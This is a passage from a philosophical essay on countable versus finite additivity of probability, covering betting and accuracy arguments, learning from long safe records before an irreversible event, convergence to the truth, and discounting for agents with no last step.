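Williamson (1999) excludes such cases by requiring that the prices of all the bets have a finite sum. A countably additive agent then avoids a loss in at least one outcome, because the total it pays is the probability-weighted average of the stakes, and the stakes cannot all be below their average. The bet on every step meets Williamson's condition, since no money changes hands until the end.

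In 2020 Richard Pettigrew argued from McGee's example that exposure to a loss from infinitely many bets is not a sign of irrationality, because nobody can avoid it. Lopez-Wild replies that some of these losses are avoidable. The statistician David Freedman had stated a relevant theorem in lecture notes from 2003. If the running totals of the bets must stay within a fixed limit, there is a book against any agent whose credences are not countably additive. McGee's bets break the limit because their payoffs keep growing.

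Lopez-Wild's own condition works less well. It requires the expected value of the first n bets to approach the expected value of the whole set. For the agent in the fair lottery, the first n sales always have an expected value of zero, while the whole set has an expected value of minus one dollar, so the book against the agent fails the condition by the agent's own probabilities. The same is true of any book built from fair bets that costs such an agent at least some fixed amount. Freedman's limit avoids the problem because it concerns only amounts of money.

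Lopez-Wild defends bounded stakes as realistic because actual gamblers have limited cash. They do, but they also make only finitely many bets, so de Finetti could appeal to realism just as well.

### Refusing to name a price

Bartha accepts that prices for all the tickets must be countably additive, but denies that an agent in de Finetti's lottery needs such prices. If every ticket must have the same price, any positive price is too high, and zero is too low because a free bet might pay.

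The agent can instead price one bet against another. Bartha defines the relative betting quotient of B to A as the number k for which the agent would consider it fair to receive k dollars if A is true and pay one dollar if B is true. The quotient of any ticket to any other is 1, and the quotient of "ticket 3 or ticket 4" to ticket 5 is 2. "Some ticket wins" has no quotient relative to ticket 5, because that quotient would have to be larger than every number. Countable additivity therefore does not apply, so it is not violated, and the agent may still price "an even ticket wins" at 50 cents.

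This solution is consistent, but it creates a problem for an agent that has to act. An agent that treated the time of an irreversible event this way could compare the risk at step 7 with the risk at step 8, but it would have no figure for the risk at step 7 to weigh against the drawbacks of a precaution at that step.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Williamson's argument applies even when the possibilities cannot be listed. If a point is chosen at random between 0 and 1 under the ordinary uniform distribution, every point has probability zero, so an agent should be willing to sell a $1 bet on each point for nothing, and will lose a dollar whichever point is chosen. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, observes that the argument therefore supports additivity over collections of any size. That would exclude every continuous distribution, including the normal curve. Almost nobody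 accepts this, and defenders of finite additivity take it as evidence that the argument was always bad.

Easwaran repairs it with an idea from Brian Skyrms. An agent has no reason to give away a bet, since it could lose money and could not gain any. So suppose it accepts only bets at prices strictly better than fair. The agent in the fair lottery thinks a bet on any single step is worthless, so it will still sell a bet on step 1 for 1/3 of a dollar, on step 2 for 1/9, on step 3 for 1/27 and so on. It collects 50 cents in total and pays out a dollar whichever step is drawn.

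The same trick fails for the points between 0 and 1. If the agent's receipts have a finite total, only finitely many of them can be above one cent, only finitely many above a tenth of a cent, and so on, so only countably many can be positive. To sell a bet on every point at a favourable price, the agent would have to receive an infinite amount of money, and then it would not lose. Favourable prices therefore give countable additivity but no stronger form of additivity.

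This answers the complaint that countable additivity is an arbitrary place to stop, but it does not answer de Finetti. The agent values the first n sales at what it receives for them, which approaches 50 cents as n grows, but it values the whole infinite set at minus 50 cents. It can therefore make any finite number of sales and still refuse to make all of them, although no finite number is best.

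Easwaran's other argument, that no prior should be lower than another on every possibility, has the same limit. Every ticket-holder in the fair lottery would want to switch to a lottery in which ticket n wins with probability 1/2ⁿ, though each lottery has only one winner. With uncountably many tickets, no prior gives every ticket positive probability, so no such comparison is possible. Stewart and Nielsen are not convinced that Easwaran's rule removes the arbitrariness. Applied to all partitions, the rule is equivalent to conglomerability on countable partitions, which is also criticized as arbitrary.

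### Arguments from accuracy

De Finetti came to prefer a test that penalizes a person's forecasts for inaccuracy and involves no bets. The usual penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A forecast of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.49 if the claim is true and 0.09 if it is false. Forecasts are incoherent if some other set of forecasts for the same claims would have a lower total penalty whichever claims turn out to be true. De Finetti proved that, for finitely many claims, the same forecasts are incoherent under this test and the betting test.

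With infinitely many claims, they can disagree. An agent that forecasts 0 for every step has a total penalty of 1 whichever step is the true one, because it is wrong only about that step. A rival that forecasts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has a penalty of 1/3 if the true step is the first and 5/6 if it is the second, but 13/12 if it is the third, and its penalty is above 1 for every later step too. No other rival has a lower penalty at every step either. A rival's penalty is finite only if its forecasts shrink towards zero, so when the true step is late enough, its forecast for that step reduces the penalty by almost nothing, while its other forecasts still add to it. Kelley (2023), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, extends the accuracy argument to countably infinite partitions in general. There the argument supports finite additivity, and the fair lottery passes the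 accuracy test.

The verdict depends on which claims are scored. Kelley and Neth, in *Accuracy and Infinity*, consider the claims "the number is at most N", for every N. The fair lottery gives each claim probability zero, but all except finitely many are true whichever number is drawn, so the total penalty is infinite. Someone certain of a single number, even the wrong one, always gets a finite penalty and so does better.

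The same argument counts against some countably additive priors, so it does not establish countable additivity. Kelley and Neth give an example which, for step numbers, amounts to giving "the step number is above N" probability 1/√(N + 1). The false claims of this form then have penalties of 1/(N + 1), whose sum is infinite because the probabilities fall so slowly. If the probability were 1/(N + 1) instead, the total would be finite. If the agent also forecasts every claim it can build from these with "and", "or" and "not", the test becomes absurdly strict, because a rival can match or beat any coherent forecaster who is not already certain of one particular number.

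One can fix this by giving later claims smaller and smaller weights in the total. Kelley and Neth describe a weighted accuracy measure, due to Walsh, under which the forecasts that are not ruled out are again exactly those that obey finite additivity. Deriving countable additivity from accuracy requires an added continuity assumption, which someone who rejects countable additivity will also reject.

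### Agents that bet one step at a time

Nobody can make and settle infinitely many bets, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the loss in the infinite book purely theoretical. This is right for an agent that sets all its prices at the start and stops after a known number of steps. But an agent with no last step can still be harmed, even if it makes only finitely many bets before any given date.

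Suppose an agent has Vovk's prior, under which the event is certain to happen but has probability zero at each step. The agent first pays 99 cents for a $1 bet that the event will happen at some step. Then, just before each step, it sells a $1 bet that the event will happen at that step, charging 1/3 of a dollar, then 1/9, then 1/27, and so on. Each transaction is favourable by the agent's own probabilities. If the event happens at step 40, the agent has made 41 bets, the dollar it wins cancels the dollar it owes, and it has lost at least 49 cents. If the event never happens, no bet pays out, and the agent still loses at least 49 cents.

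A countably additive agent that is certain the event will happen does not have this problem, because it charges for the risk at each step. If the hazard is a constant 0.001, its fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens at the next step is a tenth of a cent. It sells 1,000 of these bets on average by the time the event happens, so it collects $1 on average, which is also the fair price of a $1 bet that the event will ever happen.

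The agent with Vovk's prior can protect itself by deciding in advance to stop selling after, say, the millionth step. It is certain that the event will come after that step, so it expects a profit. But at that step one more sale also looks favourable, and if the agent decides afresh at each step, it will never stop.

Two bets are enough to guarantee a loss if the agent learns something between them. In Dubins's example, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to a long run before it reads its step counter and probability 0 afterwards, whatever the reading. It pays 49 cents for a $1 bet on a long run, reads the counter, and sells the bet for one cent, losing 48 cents. Stewart and Nielsen credit the general construction to Seidenfeld and Schervish, who in 1983 combined a bet on a claim with a conditional bet for each possible result. The parties call off all but one of the conditional bets. Under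 de Finetti's definition, this is not incoherent, because the bookmaker's plan covers infinitely many readings and no finite part of it guarantees a loss. Yet the agent makes only two bets, and both are over as soon as it has read the counter.

Both losses depend on the agent setting new prices as it goes along. An agent that instead chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it will reject any plan that is sure to lose more than some fixed amount, because such a plan has a negative expected value under the agent's prior. Bets therefore give a strong reason for countable additivity to an agent that reconsiders at every step, but a much weaker one to an agent that can bind itself in advance.

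## What an agent can learn from a long safe record

Until the irreversible event happens, the agent's only direct evidence about it is that n steps have passed without it. The conclusions the agent can draw from this depend on how its prior assigns probability to "never" and "not yet".

Suppose the agent gives probability 0.1 to the event being impossible and 0.9 to it having a constant hazard, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A run of n safe steps has probability 1 if the event is impossible and 1/(n + 1) if it has a constant hazard, so a safe record multiplies the odds in favour of "impossible" by n + 1. The odds start at 1 to 9, and after 1,000 safe steps they are 1,001 to 9, which is a probability of about 0.991. If the event has a constant hazard, Laplace's rule gives it probability 1/1,002 of happening at the next step. Multiplying this by 9/1,010, the remaining probability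 of a constant hazard, gives an overall hazard of about 9 in a million.

| Safe steps | Belief that the event is impossible | Hazard at the next step | Hazard under Laplace's rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.0375 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.918 | 0.0008 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.000009 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999991 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.000001 |

The lower the probability an agent initially assigns to failure being impossible, the longer the safe record it needs to reach the same confidence. An agent that starts at one in a million reaches even odds after about a million safe steps, but no number of safe steps can raise a probability that starts at zero.

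The result also depends on the agent's prior over hazards. Suppose it thinks that any hazard is at most 0.001, with all values up to that limit equally likely. If the event is possible, a thousand safe steps then have an average probability of about 0.63, so seeing them raises the agent's belief that the event is impossible only from 0.10 to 0.15. A record of this length is strong evidence against a hazard of 0.01 but almost no evidence against a hazard of one in a million.

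### A belief that no safe record changes

Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to the event never happening and 1/2 to it happening at some finite step, but probability 0 to it happening by any particular step, as in Vovk's priors. Both hypotheses give n safe steps probability 1 for every n, so the agent still gives "never" probability 1/2 after a thousand safe steps, or after 10¹⁰⁰.

Other finitely additive priors respond to part of the evidence. Let G again be the probability that the event happens, but beyond every named step. After n safe steps,

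P(never | n safe steps) = P(never) / S(n),

and as n grows this rises towards P(never) / (P(never) + G). The agent in the opening example put 1/2 on the named steps, 1/4 beyond them and 1/4 on "never". Its belief in "never" passes 0.499 within ten safe steps, but it can never get above 1/2.

If G is zero, the limit is 1. So if the safe record is its only evidence, an agent with a countably additive prior that gives "never" any positive probability will approach certainty of "never" if the event never happens, and will drop the belief at once if it does. This is a simple case of a general theorem about convergence to the truth. A countably additive Bayesian's credence in a claim approaches 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, except in a set of cases that the agent's own prior gives probability zero.

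### The built-in deadline

That exception matters in *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity* (Juhl and Kelly 1994), which argues on behalf of a sceptic about science. A coherent agent can miss the truth about a simple universal hypothesis in uncountably many possible worlds, even though it never rules the hypothesis out before the evidence does. Yet if the hypothesis is that an event never happens, the trivial method of believing it until the event happens succeeds in every world. The coherent agent is still certain that it will succeed, because it gives the worlds where it fails a total probability of zero. That certainty depends on countable additivity.

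One such agent also sees a light at each step that is either red or green. It gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the event never happens and the light is random. It gives the other 1/2 to the hypothesis that the event follows Laplace's rule and the light is green at every even step from some step k on, where k has probability 1/2ᵏ. Suppose the event never happens, but the light is green at every even step. After 100 steps, a random light would have produced those 50 greens with probability 1/2⁵⁰, while Laplace's rule gives the safe record probability 1/101. The agent therefore becomes almost sure that the event will happen, and grows more sure as time goes on.

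The agent makes the same mistake in every safe record where the even steps are green from some point on. There are uncountably many such records, because the lights at odd steps can be anything. For each k, a random light has probability zero of being green at every even step from k on, so by countable additivity the probability that this happens for some k is also zero. A finitely additive agent could assign the same probabilities over any finite number of steps and still think it quite likely that the light will eventually turn green for good, while giving probability zero to this happening at any particular step.

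The agent that started with 0.1 on "impossible" makes the same assumption. Before it has seen anything, it is 99 per cent sure that the event, if it comes at all, will come by step 99. Every countably additive prior that gives the event a positive probability contains such a deadline, which is what de Finetti complained about. The safe record supports "never" because it outlasts the deadline. A sceptic can fairly say that the agent assumed at the start that very late events are improbable, and did not learn it from experience. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* reports that Juhl and Kelly accordingly call countable additivity "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" and deny that it is a mere technical convenience.

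The deadline moves later with each safe step. After 1,000 safe steps, supposing that the event is possible, the agent should be 99 per cent sure that it will happen by step 100,099.

The defence of the axiom is that nobody can learn "never" without such a deadline. By the formula above, an agent that gives "never" a positive probability and has no other evidence approaches certainty of it on an endless safe record exactly when G is zero, which is to say when its beliefs about T are countably additive. The sceptic is right that the agent assumes something, but rejecting that assumption also commits an agent in advance to never approaching certainty, however long the safe record.

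According to Howson, de Finetti thought that little was lost by giving up countable additivity, because finite additivity supports strong enough versions of the long-run theorems about repeated independent trials. Under the usual strong theorem for a coin, the share of heads will approach the coin's chance of heads and stay close to it forever. With finite additivity alone, one can still prove that after enough tosses the share will very probably stay close for the next million tosses, or for any other finite number. No one could check more than that, but the difference between "never" and "beyond every named step" can't be checked in any finite number of steps.

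### Must a Bayesian be overconfident?

In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot turned the convergence theorem against the people who cite it. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that the theorem is a liability for Bayesianism as a theory of rationality, because it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

The objection has little force for a one-time irreversible event when the safe record is the agent's only evidence. A countably additive agent that gives "never" a positive probability then converges to the truth about whether the event will happen in every possible case, so its confidence is justified. Extra evidence can mislead such an agent, as the green lights did. For events that can recur, the objection is stronger even without extra evidence. Suppose a robot records near-misses, and consider the claim that they will eventually stop for good.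 An open-minded agent comes to believe this after a long enough quiet stretch and gives it up after enough new near-misses. We can therefore describe a record in which each quiet stretch lasts long enough to persuade the agent and enough near-misses follow to change its mind, so that its belief swings back and forth forever. Any finite record can continue in this way, and such records are typical by a standard topological measure of size. Yet a countably additive agent must be certain that it will not meet one.

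Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the topological standard itself requires extreme opinions, for example about long-run frequencies. In a topologically typical record, the share of steps so far with a near-miss swings between almost 0 and almost 1 forever, and few people would call it modest to expect that. They propose another test of modesty: whether investigators who disagree will let new evidence settle the matter.

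Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 that an agent that rejects countable additivity does not have to be certain of its own success. One example is the agent that puts 1/2 on "never" and 1/2 beyond every named step. If the event never happens, its belief in "never" stays at 1/2, so it gives probability 1/2 to being left in doubt forever. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, notes that people who allow imprecise probabilities also avoid Belot's argument. Huttegger prefers a nonstandard theory of probability, which is meant to express the idea that some hypotheses may stay out of reach no matter how much finite evidence there is.

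*Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest priors proposed by Elga, and by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart in 2019, allow an agent's credences to converge to certainty of a false claim, which is worse than lasting doubt. The paper calls such credences deceptive.

An example that Nielsen devised for another purpose shows how this can happen. Restated in terms of near-misses, the agent gives probability 1/2 to there being exactly one near-miss, but probability zero to its falling on any particular step. It gives the other 1/2 to a fair coin toss deciding at each step whether a near-miss occurs. Suppose the first near-miss occurs at step 40. This had probability zero under the single-near-miss hypothesis, so the agent becomes certain of the coin hypothesis, and so certain that more near-misses will follow. It stays certain however many steps pass without another. From the start, then,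 the agent gave probability 1/2 to a case in which it was bound to become certain of something false. The mechanism is the same as in Dubins's example, where any reading of the step counter convinces the agent that its run is short.

### Two kinds of convergence

Some merely finitely additive priors are deceptive and others are not. Which of them still converge to the truth depends on what "converge" means. Nielsen studied this question in *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019) and published the work as an article in 2021.

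Almost-sure convergence requires the agent's credence in a claim to approach 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, except in a set of cases with probability zero. It sets no limit on how long this takes in any case.

Almost-uniform convergence also requires a single deadline for each level of accuracy that holds in nearly all cases. For any small probability ε, we must be able to set aside a fixed collection of cases with total probability below ε. Then for every accuracy, such as 0.1 or 0.001, there must be a single step after which the credence is that close to the truth in all the remaining cases. The collection may depend on ε but not on the accuracy.

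Under countable additivity the two kinds of convergence are equivalent, by Egorov's theorem. Nielsen uses de Finetti's lottery to show that they can otherwise differ. Suppose the event happens at step T, where T is the number of the winning ticket, and let the score be 1 before step T and 0 from then on. The score converges to 0 for every value of T, but at any given step it is still 1 with probability 1, so there is no schedule. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, we can set aside the cases with T above 99, which have probability 0.01, and in all the others the score is 0 from step 99 on.

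An agent that has to decide when to rely on its beliefs needs to know a step by which they will probably be close to the truth. With almost-sure convergence alone, it may be certain that its beliefs will converge to the truth but unable to name such a step.

By Nielsen's theorem, a prior that gives every finite record positive probability converges almost uniformly if and only if it has two properties. One of these, the approximation property, requires that for every claim there be another, settled by finitely many observations, that very probably has the same truth value. The prior split evenly between "never" and "beyond every named step" lacks this property. Any claim settled by the first n observations has the same truth value whether the event never happens or happens after step n, so its truth value differs from that of "never" with probability at least 1/2.

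The other property, which Nielsen calls countable additivity on conditional hitting times, concerns the agent's own future credences. Take any claim and any threshold, such as 0.9, and consider the first step at which the agent's credence in the claim exceeds the threshold. The probabilities of the possible first steps must add up to the probability that the credence ever exceeds it. This is a limited form of countable additivity, and the hope was that accepting it would give a finitely additive agent the convergence guarantee.

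### The 2026 counterexample

In September 2026, M. Ali Khan, Arthur Paul Pedersen and Maxwell Stinchcombe proved that the theorem is false. Almost-uniform convergence implies both properties, but the two properties together do not imply it.

The error is in the order of the choices. Nielsen's proof fixes ε and an accuracy, then finds a set of cases, with probability at most ε, to exclude for that accuracy. To cover every accuracy at once, we would have to combine infinitely many of these sets. Under countable additivity, we can choose sets with probabilities at most ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, so that their union has probability at most ε. Under finite additivity, the union of infinitely many sets of tiny probability can have probability 1, as with the tickets in the fair lottery.

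Khan and colleagues built a prior for which this gap is real. It concerns a signal that can appear any number of times, and the troublesome claim is that it appears at least twice. Part of the prior, with weight α, says that the signal appears exactly once, at a step beyond any that can be named. The rest is countably additive. It gives the first signal probability 1/2ᵏ of coming at step k. After that, either no further signal ever comes or a fair coin decides at every later step. The probability of the coin depends on the highest power of two that divides k:

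| Step k of the first signal | Credence in a second signal at step k |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1/2 |
| 2, 6, 10, 14, … | 1/3 |
| 4, 12, 20, 28, … | 1/4 |
| 8, 24, 40, 56, … | 1/5 |

The rows continue in the same way. If there is only one signal, the number in the table is the agent's error at the moment it appears. Later quiet steps shrink the error towards zero, so this agent recovers, unlike the deceived agent.

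The part with weight α uses a specially chosen free ultrafilter, under which the step of the single signal is certain to be a multiple of any given power of two. For any fixed accuracy, we can therefore set aside late signals in the top rows of the table, which have very little probability, and the remaining errors are small enough. To satisfy every accuracy at once, we would have to keep only finitely many steps from each row. Every such set has probability zero under the ultrafilter, so the cases set aside would have a probability of at least α. This agent is certain to reach the truth about any given claim, but for this claim it has no schedule that works for all accuracies.

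Finite additivity alone does not prevent convergence. If we replace the numbers in the table with ones that tend to zero as k grows, such as 1/(k + 1), the prior converges almost uniformly and is still merely finitely additive. Khan and colleagues use this construction to prove another of Nielsen's results, that uncountably many merely finitely additive priors converge almost uniformly, after finding that its published proof fails too. The example also shows that almost-sure convergence for every claim does not require countable additivity.

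All of these convergent examples give "the signal never appears" probability zero, so they do not help an agent that wants to keep open both "never" and "beyond every named step". An agent that gives both positive probability cannot converge to the truth even almost surely, because on an endless safe record its credence in "never" approaches a limit below 1.

Khan and colleagues leave four questions open. The first is whether Nielsen's two properties together guarantee almost-sure convergence in general, as they do for priors built like the counterexample. The second is which condition is equivalent to almost-sure convergence, and the third is what minimal addition to the two properties would restore the theorem. The fourth is whether uncountably many priors have the hitting-time property but not the approximation property, as Nielsen claimed.

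### Chances that add up to less than one

A different argument suggests that evidence can count directly against failures of countable additivity. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* gives the example of a shaman who claims to draw whole numbers by a ritual in which number n has chance 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. These chances add up to only 1/2. Under a rival hypothesis, number n has chance 1/2ⁿ, as when one tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and counts the tosses. Whatever number the shaman draws, it was twice as probable under the coin hypothesis, so we know before hearing any draws that three of them will favour that hypothesis by 8 to 1.

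A smaller shortfall only slows the process. Suppose the chances of the separate outcomes add up to 0.9, and the rival hypothesis divides each of them by 0.9 so that they add up to 1. Every draw then favours the rival by a factor of 1/0.9. After 50 draws the factor is (1/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 194, whatever the draws are. An agent that began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses would then give the original a probability of about 0.005.

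Rescaling is impossible when every outcome has chance zero, as in a fair lottery, so the paper's general proof uses another rival. If the shortfall is ε, the rival multiplies each chance by 1 + ε and adds ε²/2ⁿ to the chance of outcome n. These chances add up to 1, and every draw favours the rival by a factor of at least 1 + ε. With a shortfall of 0.1, the combined factor after 50 draws is at least 117. The paper adds that, by a weak form of the reflection principle, an agent that foresees its confidence in the original hypothesis declining in this way should give that hypothesis probability zero before any draws.

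This is a strong argument about physical chances. We judge a chance hypothesis against other hypotheses about the same process, and we have no reason to accept one that does worse whatever happens. The paper also points out that nobody has found a process with such chances. John Norton examined dozens of designs for a machine that would run de Finetti's lottery, and none works. He also proposed his own design, but conceded in 2018 that it fails too.

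The argument does not apply to every prior about T. It requires many completed draws from the same process, and an irreversible event gives at most one per run. While the run is still safe, the evidence can even support the opposite conclusion. Suppose one hypothesis gives step n a probability of 0.9/2ⁿ and assigns the remaining 0.1 to times beyond every named step, while its rescaled rival gives step n a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Twenty safe steps have a probability of just over 0.1 under the original hypothesis and about one in a million under the rival, so they favour the original by a factor of about 105,000. The evidence favours the rival only once the event happens, and then by a factor of no more than 1/0.9. A hypothesis that assigns the 0.1 to "never" gives the safe record the same probability as the original does, however long the record gets.

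A prior can also fail to be countably additive even when every chance distribution the agent considers is countably additive. Suppose an agent is sure that the event has a constant chance of 1/m at each step, but has no idea what m is and adopts a uniform finitely additive prior over the positive whole numbers. For each value of m, the probabilities that the event first happens at each step add up to 1, so it is certain to happen eventually. Averaged over m, however, each of these probabilities is zero, because the agent is certain that m is larger than any given number. After a million safe steps, the agent is still certain that the event will happen eventually but will not happen in the next million steps.

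## How time is weighted in decisions without a last step

An agent that acts without a last step must decide how much weight to give the reward at each step. Most planning methods use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 101 counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward at step 1. These weights are equivalent to beliefs about the horizon.

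### Discounting as a prior over the horizon

Suppose the run has the same probability h of ending after each step, and the agent simply wants as much total reward as possible. It reaches step t with probability (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹. If r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the rewards on offer, the expected total is

r₁ + (1 − h)r₂ + (1 − h)²r₃ + …

If a process has a constant probability h of stopping after each step, its expected total reward is the discounted sum with γ = 1 − h. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each step, and the expected horizon is 100 steps. The probabilities of the finite horizons add up to 1, so this prior is countably additive.

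Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, describe the same equivalence in continuous time. They study reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards and usually fixes a single discount factor. Using a single factor amounts to believing that the agent faces a known, constant risk, which they call a strong assumption.

For any prior over the horizon, the weight of step t is the probability that the horizon is at least t. If the agent is certain that the run will end and its prior is countably additive, the weights fall to zero as t grows. If the prior instead puts probability 0.1 beyond every named step, or on the run never ending, every weight is at least 0.1.

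### An unknown hazard

An agent rarely knows its hazard. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what happens when it doesn't. Let λ be a constant hazard rate in continuous time, so that the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's prior for λ has the exponential density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), whose mean is k. The overall probability of survival is the average of e^(−λt) under this prior:

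S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−(1/k + t)λ) dλ

The integrals run over all positive λ. For any positive c, the integral of e^(−cλ) is 1/c, so

S(t) = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Laplace's rule gave the same formula for separate steps, with k = 1.

Hyperbolic weights fall much more slowly than exponential ones in the long run. With a known hazard rate of 0.01, a reward at time 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00005. If 0.01 is instead the mean of an exponential prior over the hazard rate, the weight is 0.09, because nearly all the runs that last that long have low hazard rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the updated belief for a wider family of priors. In the exponential case, the expected hazard rate after surviving to time t is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.01, it falls from 0.01 at the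 start to 0.005 at time 100 and 0.0009 at time 1,000.

This could explain a pattern in people's choices. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, a stranger offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow, and many people take the million. Offered $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. With k = 0.2 per day, waiting from today until tomorrow multiplies a payment's value by 1/1.2, so $1.1 million tomorrow is worth about $917,000 today. Waiting from day 365 to day 366 multiplies it by 74/74.2, so the larger sum is worth more. Exponential discounting cannot produce both choices, because each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion.

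An agent can show this pattern and be consistent. If the offer is still open on day 365, an agent that has updated its beliefs expects a hazard of only about 0.003 per day and still prefers to wait. It would change its mind only if it forgot the year's evidence and went back to its original prior.

Fedus and colleagues also found a way to train agents with hyperbolic weights. For k = 1, the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t) is the average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1. An agent can therefore learn the value of its actions under many discount factors at once and combine the results.

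Because of this slow fall, the run has an infinite expected length even though it is certain to end, as under Laplace's rule. An agent with this prior therefore expects an infinite total from any steady reward, however small, so countable additivity alone does not keep the values finite.

### Complete patience

Some economists think no period should count for less merely because it comes later. But if infinitely many periods are weighted equally, each weight must be zero, as in de Finetti's lottery.

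The natural substitute is the long-run average, which is the limit of the average reward over the first n steps. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) derives this criterion from axioms for bounded rewards. The long-run average is also a limiting case of discounting. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, Marinacci (1998) recalls a classic theorem that as the discount factor γ tends to 1, the discounted average (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) has a limit exactly when the long-run average exists, and the two are then equal.

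The long-run average often does not exist. For example, a stream that has value 1 at steps whose number begins with the digit 1, and 0 at all others, has no long-run average because those steps have no natural density.

A Banach limit assigns a value to every bounded stream, including this one. It is a rule L with these properties:

- The value of a sum of two streams is the sum of their values, and multiplying a stream by a constant multiplies its value by that constant.
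- A stream with no negative rewards has a value of at least 0.
- A stream of 1s has the value 1.
- Dropping the first reward and moving all the others one step earlier leaves the value unchanged.

Marinacci proves that Banach limits correspond exactly to finitely additive weights on sets of steps, where a set's weight stays the same if every step in it moves one later. This invariance is one definition of a uniform prior on the whole numbers. Every single step therefore has weight zero, and so does any finite stretch of time. A billion steps without reward make no difference to a patient agent if the later rewards are the same.

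Some Banach limits agree with the long-run average whenever it exists. We can get one by applying a free ultrafilter to the running averages, but nobody can specify which ultrafilter. Marinacci therefore avoids picking one Banach limit. If the only further requirement is that finite stretches do not matter, his criterion takes the lowest value that any Banach limit gives. This value is the limit, as m grows, of the lowest average reward over any m consecutive steps in the stream.

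Marinacci's first criterion is extremely cautious. Consider a stream that equals 1 at every step except for a run of k zeros starting at step 10ᵏ, for each positive integer k. The zeros are rare enough that the long-run average is 1, but the runs grow without bound, so the first criterion gives the stream a value of 0. Marinacci's second criterion, the Pólya index, allows only weights that agree with natural density and gives the stream a value of 1.

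Complete patience also has an awkward result when rewards shrink toward zero. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1/n at every step n. For any ε > 0, only finitely many rewards are larger than ε, and the steps where they occur have zero total weight, so the value of the stream is at most ε. Since this holds for every ε, the value is 0. The agent therefore ranks the stream no higher than getting nothing, even though every reward is positive and their sum grows without limit.

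Economists usually require that a gain at any one step make a stream better. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, cite several proofs that this conflicts with treating all periods alike. One partial remedy is to compare totals when averages tie. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* shows that its axioms are compatible with rules that compare running totals. Under such a rule, a stream with a gain of 1/n at each step n ranks above a stream of zeros, because its total is ahead from the first step on.

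### An irreversible choice with no best time

Suppose an agent can press a button once. If it presses at step n, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/n at every later step. It gets nothing before then, and nothing if it never presses.

For a patient agent, pressing at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, because the steps before it have zero weight. Pressing one step later is always worth more, so no step is best.

A discounting agent can be compared on the same scale if step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, so that the weights add up to 1. The steps after n have total weight γⁿ, so pressing at step n has value γⁿ(1 − 1/n). Waiting from step n to step n + 1 multiplies this value by γn²/(n² − 1), which is more than 1 exactly when n² is less than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, waiting increases the value while n is below 10. At n = 10 the factor is 0.99 × 100/99 = 1, so steps 10 and 11 tie for best.

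| Step at which the agent presses | Value to the patient agent | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.761 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.814 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.362 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00004 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9999, the best steps at which to press are 100 and 101. As γ approaches 1, the best step gets later without limit and its value approaches 1. But these plans converge to never pressing, which is worth 0. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* studies decisions like this, where a sequence of apparently sensible choices converges to one far worse than their values would suggest.

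*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses several related puzzles. In one, a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven. At the end of that day, before he has been to Heaven, he gets the same offer again. He accepts every time and never leaves Hell. In another, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave Eden. For each piece, she is better off eating it whatever she does with the others, so she eats them all.

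If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think she should ignore this reasoning and take some large finite number. No number is best, just as no lifespan is best if God offers you any finite lifespan you like. Similarly, a patient agent that can commit to pressing at step 1,000,000 falls only a millionth of a unit short of the most it could hope for.

They conclude that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she decides piece by piece, cannot bind herself and is sure that no choice affects her later ones. On their view, she ends up badly off because she cannot bind herself, which does not show that she is irrational. They use the same reasoning to defend merely finitely additive beliefs against arguments from infinite sets of bets. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defense has surprising implications for other debates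 in decision theory and should be rejected.

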